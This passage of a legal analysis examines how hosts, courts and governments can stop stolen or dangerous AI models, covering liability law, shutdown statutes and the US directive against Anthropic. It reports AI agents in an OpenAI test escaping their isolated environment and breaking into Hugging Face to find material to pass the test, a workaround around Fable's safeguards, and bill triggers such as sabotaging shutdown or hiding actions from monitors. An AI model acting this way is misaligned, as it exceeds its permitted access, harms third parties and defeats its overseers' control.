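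American law raises the same question, because section 512 protects a company from liability that arises "by reason of the storage at the direction of a user". Appeals courts have read those words to cover a video site's automatic conversion and playback of uploaded films. But those functions gave viewers access to the stored file, while inference ordinarily doesn't give anyone access to the weights.

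The classification has limited effect. Safe harbours protect companies from liability, but a company outside them is not automatically liable, and section 512 expressly preserves its other defences. A cloud company outside them would have no duty to stop the model unless another law or a court order created one. It might also be unable to check a complaint, because customers can encrypt their storage and neither American nor EU law requires intermediaries to monitor everything their customers do.

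### What an American host risks after *Cox v. Sony*

A takedown notice is persuasive because ignoring it may lead to a lawsuit. In March 2026 the US Supreme Court greatly reduced that risk in a case against Cox, an internet access provider. Sony and other record companies had sent Cox more than 163,000 notices about subscribers who were sharing music. Over two years Cox cut off 32 subscribers for repeat infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury had awarded the record companies $1 billion.

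The US Supreme Court unanimously reversed the judgment against Cox on 25 March, according to SCOTUSblog's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Seven justices held that a service provider is liable for contributing to a user's infringement only if it induced the infringement or offered a service tailored to it. A provider is not liable merely because it keeps serving a customer it knows is infringing. The record companies had argued that the safe harbour in section 512 would make no sense unless providers could be liable in such cases, but the majority replied that the section only creates defences. Justice Sotomayor, who agreed with the result but not the reasoning, warned that the ruling made the safe harbour obsolete.

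A cloud company that rents general-purpose processors doesn't induce infringement or offer a service tailored to it, so it would probably owe nothing for contributing to infringement if it ignored a developer's copyright notice. In *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, law professor Ochoa objects that the Supreme Court majority failed to distinguish between a product the seller no longer controls and a service the provider can end. That objection applies strongly to a cloud company, which can cut off one customer without affecting the others, but courts have to follow the majority.

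The court in Cox did not decide the separate question of vicarious liability, which falls on someone who can supervise the infringement and profits directly from it. A lower court had cleared the company on this point because subscribers paid the same monthly fee whatever they did online. A cloud company charges by the hour, so it earns more the longer the stolen model runs. But it could argue that it would earn just as much from a customer running weather forecasts on the same processors.

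### Orders that do not require fault

In the European Union, a court can order an innocent intermediary to help. EU copyright law requires member states to let rightsholders seek injunctions against companies whose services someone else uses to infringe, and the Enforcement Directive extends this to other intellectual property rights. The Trade Secrets Directive has no such provision, so a developer outside the EU, which has no database right and whose copyright is doubtful, would have to find a national law that allows such an order. The Digital Services Act does not prevent these orders, because Articles 4, 5 and 6, which cover networks, temporary copies and hosts, leave courts and authorities free to order a company to end or prevent an infringement.

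Article 9 of the DSA sets out what an order against illegal content must include, but the power to issue one must come from another law. The order must give its legal basis and reasons, identify the content precisely and explain how to challenge the order. The company must tell the authority without undue delay what it did in response. It must also inform the customer no later than when it complies, unless the authority sets a different time. An authority could use that exception to keep the order secret from the customer until police had secured the disks.

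The territorial scope of an order under the EU's Digital Services Act must be no wider than strictly necessary. Under the act's preamble, an order should normally take effect only in the member state that issued it, unless the content breaks EU law directly or the rights at stake require wider scope. A company can comply with an order against a web page by hiding the page from visitors in one country, but blocking French users from a model does not stop the model running on a machine in Singapore. An order meant to stop the model has to apply where the machine is, which raises the same objections as a worldwide injunction against a search engine.

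American courts have narrower powers over companies in the copyright safe harbour. Section 512(j) lets a judge order a host to disable particular material, close an identified customer's account, or take another step if it is the least burdensome of the comparably effective options. The host must first receive notice and a chance to appear, unless the order preserves evidence or has no material adverse effect on the host's network. A developer could argue that suspending one account has no such effect. The subsection does not require notice to the customer, so the host could attend the hearing without the thief learning of it. After *Cox*, the host may argue that a court cannot enjoin a company that has not infringed, and the subsection does not clearly settle whether it can.

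Internet access providers and other networks have the strongest protection. They keep the American safe harbour without having to act on takedown notices, since they store nothing to take down. In the EU, Article 4 of the DSA protects them if they did not start the transmission, choose its recipient or change its content. But section 512(j) lets a court order an American network to block a specific online location outside the United States. European and British courts issue similar orders far more often, usually to block piracy sites. English courts have also used their general power to grant injunctions to have sites selling counterfeit goods blocked, and could perhaps do the same for a site selling access to a stolen model.

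Blocking internet addresses would cut off customers in one country but leave the model running, and customers could get around the block with a virtual private network, which routes their traffic through another country. It can also block unrelated businesses, because many share a cloud company's addresses. Italy requires networks to block reported pirate streams within 30 minutes, and in October 2024 its system blocked part of Google Drive by mistake. Blocking would be more useful against agents that need the internet to do harm, if someone could identify the agents' addresses faster than the agents changed them.

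### Deadlines of one hour and 48 hours

"Expeditiously" is vague, and some newer laws set a fixed deadline. Since June 2022, an authority in one EU member state has been able to order a host in another to remove terrorist content within one hour. If the host has never received such an order before, the authority must normally explain the procedure to it at least 12 hours in advance. The host must comply first, but the authority in its home state can check the order within 72 hours and cancel its effect if it seriously violates the regulation or fundamental rights. The host must keep the removed material for six months in case of an appeal or investigation. A host that persistently fails to comply can be fined up to 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

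The US TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove intimate images published without the subject's consent, including images made with AI, within 48 hours of a request from the person shown or a representative. No official needs to be involved. Platforms had until May 2026 to set up a procedure for these requests, and they must make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the act, which has no counter-notice procedure.

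| | EU terrorist content regulation | TAKE IT DOWN Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who can demand removal | A national authority | The person shown, or a representative |
| Deadline | 1 hour | 48 hours |
| Companies covered | Hosts that make users' content public and offer services in the EU | Public platforms for users' content |
| Check on mistakes | Review by the host's home state; appeal to a court | None comparable |
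| Preservation | Six months | Not required |

Neither law covers someone running a stolen model privately on rented processors. The EU regulation applies only to material that reaches the public, and the American act only to images. If the 48-hour rule were applied to models, a rival could shut down a lawful service by falsely claiming to own its weights. Two days would also give a thief who had been warned more than enough time to move a terabyte of weights.

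The one-hour rule is a better pattern. A public authority could examine the evidence of theft or danger, identify the account, and order the host to suspend it and preserve the disks. A court could review the suspension within days. But proving that a set of weights is stolen requires comparing it with the original, while an official can usually recognise a terrorist video by watching it. The authority would need to make the comparison before the hour began.

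The cross-border part is harder to copy. A German order binds a host in Ireland because both countries accepted the same regulation in advance, and it binds an American host only because that host chooses to offer services in the EU. A one-hour deadline does not legally bind a company in a country that has not agreed to anything similar.

### Closing an account voluntarily

Cloud companies' terms of service usually forbid illegal use and allow immediate suspension, so a host that believes the developer's claim can suspend the account without deciding whether the law requires it to. In January 2021 Amazon's cloud business gave the social network Parler about a day's notice before suspending it over violent posts. Parler sued, and a judge in Seattle refused to order Amazon to restore the service. Parler was back online with another host about five weeks later, and a thief with a spare copy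 of the weights could probably switch hosts faster.

A host's voluntary decisions can be inconsistent. Hugging Face had no detailed content policy in 2022, when a user uploaded GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from an extremist message board. The company's chief executive first proposed leaving the model online with more warnings, but staff later blocked all access to it. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reported that the site removed models that sang in Xi's voice but kept models that did essentially the same thing with Joe Biden's.

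Other businesses can put pressure on the host. Payment companies pushed Civitai, a site for image models, to ban models that imitate real people, but 404 Media found that users had copied more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. Users had time to do this because Civitai announced the ban before removing the models. A developer seeking a suspension should therefore ask the host to act first and explain afterwards, though in the EU the host must generally give the customer a statement of reasons by the time the suspension takes effect.

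Customer identity rules could make suspensions last longer by preventing the same person from opening a new account under another false name. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify their foreign customers' identities and report those who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The Biden administration left office a year later without finalizing the rule. The reporting duty covered training, so running a finished model would not have triggered it.

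China already requires customers of many network services to register under their real names. EU law requires companies that register domain names to collect and verify their customers' details, but has no similar general rule for cloud companies. A thief can get around identity checks by using a stolen passport or paying someone else to open the account, and an AI system with money might do the same. But false documents take time to obtain and leave a record that investigators can compare across companies.

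### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 AI agents attacked the hosting company Hugging Face, and the response did not depend on an order from a court or regulator. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of an unreleased research model and of GPT-5.6 Sol, with some safeguards turned off, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The agents began reaching the public internet on 8 July. They looked for material that would help them pass the test, guessed that Hugging Face might have it, and broke into parts of its production systems between 11 and 13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report.

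Hugging Face detected the intrusion through its own monitoring, then closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an attack by autonomous agents and acknowledged that the company did not know which model they used. By then the company had reported the attack to law enforcement. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker and blocked the material. The company instead used a downloadable Chinese model on its own machines.

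On 17 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a worried customer, whether the attack had affected its data. Two days later an alert in OpenAI's systems led it to investigate the test. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials, and that its own investigation had found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) publicly acknowledged that Hugging Face had stopped the activity on its own systems before the two teams connected.

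Hugging Face needed no legal authority for any of this, because a company can shut an intruder out of its own machines. It had no such power over OpenAI's computers, where the models were still running, so it could not have stopped them even if it had known where they were. The agents could still try other targets.

If nobody had found the link to OpenAI, Hugging Face could have turned to the companies whose services the agents had used. The agents had kept files in a customer's account at a storage service and relayed their traffic through an application that another customer ran on Modal, a cloud company. The accounts belonged to people whose only fault was leaving them poorly protected, and Modal confirmed that its own platform was not compromised. Both companies could have suspended the accounts under their ordinary terms of service, and Hugging Face could have sued unknown defendants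 and sought subpoenas for the records. The agents had also downloaded four private collections of Hugging Face's source code. Copyright clearly protects source code, so a DMCA notice would have suited any copies found on a storage service better than it suits model weights.

Those steps would have closed routes and produced evidence, but only OpenAI could stop the models. It began disabling the test soon after the alert and reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work involving that family of research models. It stopped all training and inference of the main model and its derivatives on 25 July, then found another version from the same family and shut it down on 29 July. Although OpenAI was willing to act and had complete control of its own machines, it needed nine days after making the connection to find every running version. A foreign court order would probably not have sped up the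 search.

OpenAI had earlier warnings. On 27 June a security alert led staff to agents in a similar test that were misusing an internal service, and the on-call team advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 5 July OpenAI found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the service. It took the service offline but resumed testing two days later. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response. In a lawsuit or prosecution, these records would be important evidence of what the company knew, although they do not show that anyone intended an attack on Hugging Face.

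Legislators responded by proposing duties for developers. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reported that the AI Kill Switch Act would cover companies earning at least $500 million a year from AI. That would include OpenAI but not a small storage company whose customer's account the agents had used. Perez proposes an emergency power to order a halt at the infrastructure level, which would cover such a storage company, but only within one country.

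Conditions in this incident were unusually favourable. Both companies were American, the developer was willing to stop its own models, and the two compared evidence within days. If a foreign thief had been running the same agents, Hugging Face could have defended itself just as well, but nobody would have had to tell it who was responsible.

### The example case

The developer's quickest option is to contact the hosting company's abuse or security team in B, without waiting for the procedures in A or C. The developer should identify the account, show why it believes the weights are its own, and ask the company to suspend the processors and preserve the disks before telling the customer. It could also offer to cover the company's losses if the claim proves wrong. A cooperative company that already knows which account is involved could stop the model within hours.

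If the company hesitates, the developer's leverage depends on which country B is. If B is an EU state, a well-documented report under Article 16 of the DSA could end the company's immunity, though a claim for damages would still need a basis in national law. If B is the United States, a copyright notice carries little threat after *Cox*, so an injunction based on trade secrets is more likely to work. The developer could still try a DMCA subpoena to identify the customer, but it would have to argue that copyright covers weights.

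The developer should also ask the company to search its other accounts for the same payment details, email address or connection patterns. Only the company can run this search, and it cannot see accounts at its competitors. The company could warn them, but privacy law may limit what it can share, and a competitor in another country would have to decide for itself whether to act.

Some hosts deliberately ignore complaints and advertise that they do. In February 2025, the United States, Britain and Australia imposed sanctions on Zservers, a Russian host that had served a ransomware gang. Such a company is unlikely to respond to a notice, so the developer would have to approach the owner of the building that houses its servers, the networks that connect them or the police in C. A supplier or lender may also be able to pressure a host that has just bought several million dollars' worth of processors.

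## Government orders to suspend a model

A government can order a developer to withdraw a model without going to court or asking another state for help. The United States did this in June 2026, and users around the world lost access to two of the most capable models that evening. An order like this works well against a company that holds the weights and has a lot to lose in the country giving the order. Few governments have the power to suspend a copy that someone else runs on a server abroad.

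### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. As Perez describes it, Fable was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies could use with some safeguards lifted. In Fable, filters passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that an American official confirmed the department had sent it. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reported that Anthropic would face criminal and civil penalties if it gave any foreign national, anywhere, access to either model without a licence. The ban also covered the company's foreign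 employees. Anthropic had no quick way to sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone and published its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Perez cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to comply.

The two sides disagreed about what had gone wrong. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both the company and the government had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could produce a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or pull the model. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and had exposed only a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a workaround. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both accounts and calls the facts murky.

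Outsiders could not settle the dispute, because the letter gave no technical details and Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence. In July Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk. He also said that other departments had not reviewed it and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

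Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that a second letter, on 26 June, let approved organisations use Mythos again after Anthropic promised to work with the government on standards for future releases. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocked the disputed technique. The Commerce Department dropped the remaining controls on 30 June, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the Commerce Secretary confirmed the change. Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the first letter, but Mythos returned only for about 100 vetted American institutions, according to Maldonado's *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*.

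### Why it worked, and why it would not reach a thief

Anthropic disagreed with the order but obeyed it. Its offices, managers and bank accounts are in the United States, where a wilful breach of export control law can bring up to 20 years in prison. It also controlled the weights and all access to them, so the government didn't need to find a data centre or persuade a foreign judge.

A stolen copy would have kept running despite the order. A licence requirement restricts what a technology's owner may transfer, but a thief already has the technology and presumably won't apply for a licence. If the thief had used a false name, a letter sent to that name would also have had no effect.

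The department could try sending a similar letter to an American hosting company whose customer was running the stolen model. The company would face the same penalties as Anthropic did and could close the account anywhere in the world. But officials would have to show that renting processors to the customer, or letting him use a model on them, counts as an export.

### Whether remote use is an export

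The June letter was an "is informed" notice, which lets BIS privately impose a new licence requirement on a single company. The agency had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China, as Just Security notes, but had not applied one to an AI model before.

The letter cited two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One lets BIS require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The other lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The first is an odd basis for an order that also covered Canadians and Britons. On the second, four members of the House asked whether the department had followed the consultation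 and public notice process that the statute requires (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

It is also unclear whether giving people access to Fable is an export at all, because they send prompts and get answers but never receive the model's weights. American rules treat the "release" of controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country, but BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not in itself a release. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, the agency also said that using software remotely is not an export.

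The government's best reply is that someone can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this to reverse engineering software. With enough work, people can turn a finished program back into something like its source code, yet the rule on releases to foreigners inside the United States does not cover finished programs. If the possibility of reverse engineering doesn't bring a program under the rule, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should bring a model under it.

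Rozenshtein also suggests that an answer that helps someone build a cyber weapon might count as technology under export law, which defines the term as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. This would support a ban on such answers better than a ban on all foreign use, which would need proof that Anthropic's filters could not separate those answers from others.

Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. Such a case is difficult because the export control statute exempts the department's decisions from the usual American procedure for judicial review. The settlement a week later did not resolve the legal questions. The objections to treating remote use as an export still seem stronger than the replies.

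These orders matter less for the weights themselves. Rozenshtein considers weights the clearest fit for export control, and sending them to a foreign server looks like an ordinary transfer of technology. The Biden administration added an entry for model weights to the control list in January 2025, but the Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule containing the entry, and removed the entry in November 2026. Most weights now probably fall into the default category, which needs no licence for most destinations unless officials have sent a letter requiring one. Prosecutors would usually do better to charge someone who steals weights with trade secret theft than with an export violation.

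Congress could settle the argument over remote use. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. The bill went to the Senate Banking Committee and had no vote scheduled in the spring (ModernAction, *Remote Access Security Act*). A Senate version had been with the same committee since December 2025 (WTFVote, *Remote Access Security Act*). On 3 December 2026 the committee's chair, Tim Scott, signalled support for adding a group of bills on chip sales to China to the annual defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). If the Remote Access Security Act is in that group, it could become law quickly. The act would strengthen a future letter to a developer or an American host, but foreign hosts would still decide whether to obey.

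### Controlling the chips instead

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 avoids the question by regulating chips, which are clearly exports when shipped. According to BIS (2026), the rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from using data centres in third countries to access chips they cannot buy.

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, in another country under an American arms embargo, or in Macau. The rule still applies after the first sale, so an owner who later starts serving such companies may need a licence too. Data centres that already served them must get a licence within 90 days, by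 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions".

That threat could worry a host in a country that American officials cannot enter, because the host will want more chips. It is one of the few ways a government can pressure the owner of machines abroad without the other country's cooperation. But the rule's threshold is too high to catch a typical thief. It applies above 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip power, counted across a data centre or several linked ones. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 of them, while a stolen model with a trillion weights might run on sixteen. The rule also depends on the customer's nationality, which a false name can hide.

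Even above the threshold, losing access to future chips does not disable those already installed. The host might close the account to protect its supply, but only after US officials had identified the host and made the threat credible. This could work within days against a large cloud company that buys new chips every quarter, but might not work at all against a host that bought its chips through smugglers.

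### Powers written for AI

The June directive relied on a trade law because the United States had no statute for stopping a model. Of the forty AI governance instruments Perez surveyed, only seven contain a binding requirement to stop something or to be able to stop it: the EU's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two Chinese regulations, two Korean statutes and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence. The other thirty-three either don't mention stopping or mention it without legal force.

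The count of seven includes California's law, which fits only loosely. It requires a developer to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours if the customer has altered the system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-made. The rule does not concern danger, and the system keeps running for everyone else. Only three of the seven are aimed at a system in operation: the EU's act, Vietnam's law and the older of Korea's two statutes.

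Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission, where necessary and appropriate, request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict its availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. Although the Act calls this a request, a provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Before making a request, the Commission can open a dialogue with the provider and accept binding promises instead. Perez notes that no other binding provision in his survey applies to the general-purpose model itself.

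Article 93 applies to anyone who places a model on the EU market, wherever they are based, and most foreign providers must appoint a representative in the EU. An American or Chinese developer with European customers therefore has a commercial reason to comply. But the power covers only a model's availability on the European market, so a provider could comply by blocking European users and keep running the model elsewhere. Someone who steals a model and runs it privately is not placing it on a market, and a host that only rents processors to the thief is not the model's provider.

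The act has more direct provisions for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, but officials cannot stop a system themselves. People who oversee the system must be able to interrupt it, and a business using it must suspend it if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. National authorities can order a withdrawal or a recall, which can include disabling a system that customers already have. They can allow up to 15 working days for this, a deadline better suited to dealing with a faulty product than with an intruder.

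Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, gives officials a more direct power. Under Article 12, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, but the competent state agency can also require a temporary suspension "when necessary", without waiting for the company to fail to act. An unofficial English translation on the Vietnamese government's portal does not specify who must obey the agency. If the Vietnamese text doesn't either, officials might argue that they can order a host to suspend a system, though a court could read the power as covering only the developers and providers named earlier in the article.

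In Korea, the head of any central government agency can ask a company that develops or uses "intelligent information technology", or provides services based on it, to activate an emergency shutdown. An agency head can do this only when there is imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The company must comply unless it has good cause to refuse. Perez doubts that this would work in a real emergency, because the power is spread across the whole government and no office exists to run it. The statute that grants this power lets the science minister recommend, but not require, that companies build the shutdown function, so an agency might ask for something the company can't do.

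Korea's newer AI statute, in force since January 2026, applies to conduct abroad that affects Korean users or the Korean market, and it requires large foreign companies to appoint a local agent. After an investigation, the science minister can order an AI company to end a breach of its safety duties. The maximum fine for disobeying is 30 million won (about $20,000), which is small enough for a large developer to ignore.

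China's rules address a different concern, the spread of illegal content. Its 2023 rules on generative AI let regulators suspend a domestic service that refuses to correct violations. For services offered to people in China from abroad, Article 20 requires the internet regulator to have the relevant agencies take technical and other measures, which in practice means blocking. China can block a service quickly because it needs no cooperation from abroad, but the model keeps running for everyone outside the country. A regulation on chatbots that imitate human companions, in force since July 2026, requires a provider that discovers a major security threat to limit or stop its service and keep the records.

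| Power | Who can use it | When | What it can stop | Against a stolen copy run privately abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | Where necessary and appropriate | A model's availability on the EU market | No: the thief places nothing on the market |
| Vietnam's AI law, Article 12 | Competent state agency | After a serious incident | A system in operation | Only with the host state's help |
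| Korea's emergency shutdown | Head of any central agency | Imminent harm to life or body | A system in operation | Only with the host state's help |
| China's rules on foreign services | Internet regulator, through other agencies | A breach of Chinese law | Access from within China | Can block access, not the copy |
| US export control letter | Commerce Department | At officials' discretion, within the export statute | Transfers, and perhaps remote use | Only through a host within American reach |

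California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, came closer to covering hosts than any of these. It would have required developers to be able to shut down a model and all the derivatives they controlled, and it would have placed a similar duty on companies that operate large computing clusters. The first duty would not have covered a stolen copy, because the developer does not control it, but the second would have applied to a Californian host running that copy.

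### The AI Kill Switch Act

The best-known American proposal since then is H.R. 9917, which Representative Ted Lieu introduced on 23 July 2026 with one co-sponsor. It went to a House subcommittee on cybersecurity and has not become law. Lieu had signed the June letter questioning the directive against Anthropic, and his bill would replace that kind of improvised order with a process that has defined triggers and an appeal.

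The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to AI technology that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. It would cover a company that operates such technology or a system that incorporates it, offers it to others through a hosted service or similar means, and, together with its affiliates, earns at least $500 million a year from it. Models offered only for personal, academic or non-commercial use would be exempt. Within 90 days, and every year after that, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to update the definitions of covered companies and technology, considering, among other things, how a developer makes its weights available.

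The Secretary could order a company to act after deciding that a "covered incident" has occurred. This means that the system has:

- sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- done something its developer or operator did not intend, killing at least ten people or causing at least $100 million in damage
- hidden a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
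- pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by gaining unauthorised access to its own weights

The last item is broad enough to include many ordinary malfunctions. But the Secretary must decide that an incident has happened, so strong evidence that one is about to happen would not be enough for an emergency order. The bill also excludes anything that occurs during "red-teaming or other structured testing". It defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, but leaves "other structured testing" undefined. OpenAI's agents were being tested when they broke into Hugging Face, and a company in that position could argue that no covered incident had occurred. The text is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, which may explain the gap. Excluding only events that stay inside the test environment would close the gap.

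A company that received an order would have to carry it out as soon as practicable, preserve the weights and records, warn users where it could, and confirm that it had complied. Officials would then have to check by audit, inspection or other forensic means. This check is stricter than the sworn statements that the FTC's deletion orders relied on, and it is possible because the company and its machines are known. Disobeying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day, in each case after notice and a hearing.

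The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but would have to comply in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of its issue. This process is reasonable in a real emergency, when pausing the order during an appeal would defeat its purpose. But it is harsh if the order is a mistake, because the company might lose most of a week's business before anyone outside the department looked at the evidence.

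The bill isn't limited to American companies, so it could cover a foreign developer that earned enough from a hosted model. It might also cover a cloud company that sells access to such a model under its own name. It would not cover a cloud company that only rents out processors, even if the company knew what each customer was running. The Secretary could investigate abroad only "consistent with applicable law", which normally means with the other country's consent.

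Unauthorised copies fall almost entirely outside the bill, because a thief is very unlikely to earn $500 million a year from a stolen model. If a model escaped with its own weights, the escape would be a covered incident and the Secretary could order the developer to act. However, the shutdown capability that the bill requires would work only on copies the developer still controlled, not on the escaped one. The order might still help by stopping the developer's own copies from assisting the escaped one and by preserving evidence of how it got out.

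### Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The British government has approached the problem by regulating the companies that run infrastructure. Its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, would update rules from 2018 and extend them to data centres with a capacity of at least one megawatt, or ten megawatts if a company runs the centre only for itself. The 2018 rules already cover cloud services, including foreign ones with British customers, but exempt small companies.

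The bill deals more with security than with AI. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, and Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, have proposed changing that, and in October 2026 the government put forward its own clause on AI incidents. However, the most useful provision for a stolen model was already in the original bill, and would let a minister direct a regulated company to take specified steps against a threat to its network and information systems if national security required it. Ignoring a direction could cost up to £17 million or 10 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

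A minister could give such a direction directly to the company running the machines, even if it only rents out processors. Neither Article 93 nor the American bill allows this for such a company. For example, the minister might direct a data centre near London to isolate one customer's servers. The power is most suitable if the model is attacking other systems from those servers. If the model is instead writing code for the thief, the company's systems are working normally, and the minister would have to explain what threatened them.

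A foreign cloud company could also receive a direction, but its machines would be outside British territory. If it had many British customers, it would probably comply, as Google did with the Canadian search order. The rules would not cover a host with no British business.

### Arbitrary use

Critics of the June directive mainly object that officials acted against one company, by private letter, on undisclosed evidence. Representative Gregory Meeks complained that the government increasingly makes major policy this way instead of through rules that apply equally to everyone. There were also grounds to suspect a grudge, since the Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities.

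Officials can argue that a dangerous model may do its damage before a normal rulemaking has begun. Kessler told Congress that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". The need for speed justifies acting before a hearing, as it does for an ex parte injunction. But a judge who grants such an injunction requires sworn evidence and sets an early date to hear the other side, and a ministry can do the same in an emergency. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair statutory process.

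Maldonado proposes written notice, time to fix the fault and an appeal, and would reserve a worldwide shutdown for a credible risk of catastrophe. She points out that Mythos returned under restricted access, which shows that a narrower order was available. Her proposal is persuasive for a flaw in a filter, which the developer can repair, but it would be dangerous for a stolen model, because notice gives the thief time to move the weights. A good statute should treat the two cases differently. H.R. 9917 comes closer to this than the export rules, because it at least requires action in proportion to the incident.

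The directive has also increased the pressure on companies to comply with voluntary arrangements. An executive order signed ten days before the directive invited developers to show new models to the government up to 30 days before release, and stated that this was not compulsory. In late June, OpenAI delayed the general release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, under protest. Kessler told Congress that companies now know that BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary path. Such a threat can suspend a lawful model faster than a formal order can, and leaves the company with no order to appeal.

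### Users abroad

The sudden shutdown harmed people who had no part in the dispute. British lawmakers noted that hospitals, companies and researchers were using Fable when it was shut down. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) write in *Sovereign by necessity?* that business and government users in allied countries got no warning and had no remedy under their contracts. Some were using the models to find weaknesses in their own systems, so an order meant to prevent cyberattacks also weakened some users' defences against them.

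Chavez proposes that the US government cut off allies only for listed reasons, such as the theft of weights or a serious security breach, and that it normally give them notice and a chance to fix the problem first. Systems that hospitals and other essential services rely on would keep running even during a full cut-off. He would write these limits into agreements first and eventually into statute, because a president can cancel a mere promise overnight.

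The exception for essential services is sensible when the danger comes from particular users, but it is harder to defend when the model itself is dangerous, since a hospital's copy may be as dangerous as anyone else's. In that case, a backup would protect these services better. H.R. 9917 directs officials to consider moving dependent services to an earlier model or another system, and preparing for this in advance would cost little.

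Cut-offs also encourage other countries to stop relying on foreign providers. In June, the European Commission proposed sorting cloud and AI services into four levels of protection from foreign government interference and requiring public agencies to use the higher levels for sensitive work. Other users may prefer open-weight models, which nobody can recall once they are released. Both choices protect users from arbitrary orders but also leave fewer models that a justified order could stop.

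Whether a suspension is justified depends partly on what other models are available. Maldonado would require the government to show that a model's dangerous ability isn't already present in open or foreign models. In July 2026, British and American government testers compared Kimi K3, a Chinese model about to be released with open weights, with the best closed American models. Woodward and Rogoyski report that on 41 tasks that involved attacking part of a web browser, Kimi never gained full control, while the best closed models did so on about twenty. The testers had turned off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary users would have seen a smaller difference. Still, withdrawing the strongest closed models at that time could have denied attackers abilities that Kimi lacked. The gap is narrowing, which weakens the argument for a suspension.

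### Limits in trade treaties

A foreign company that loses access to a market may ask its government to complain under trade law. The World Trade Organization's agreement on services, GATS, restricts how members treat foreign services in sectors they have promised to open. In 2005 the WTO's Appellate Body held that an American ban on remote gambling broke such a promise, because a complete ban amounts to a quota of zero. A country that blocked a foreign AI service could face the same argument, depending on which sectors it had promised to open and where AI belongs on a list of service sectors negotiators drew up in the early 1990s.

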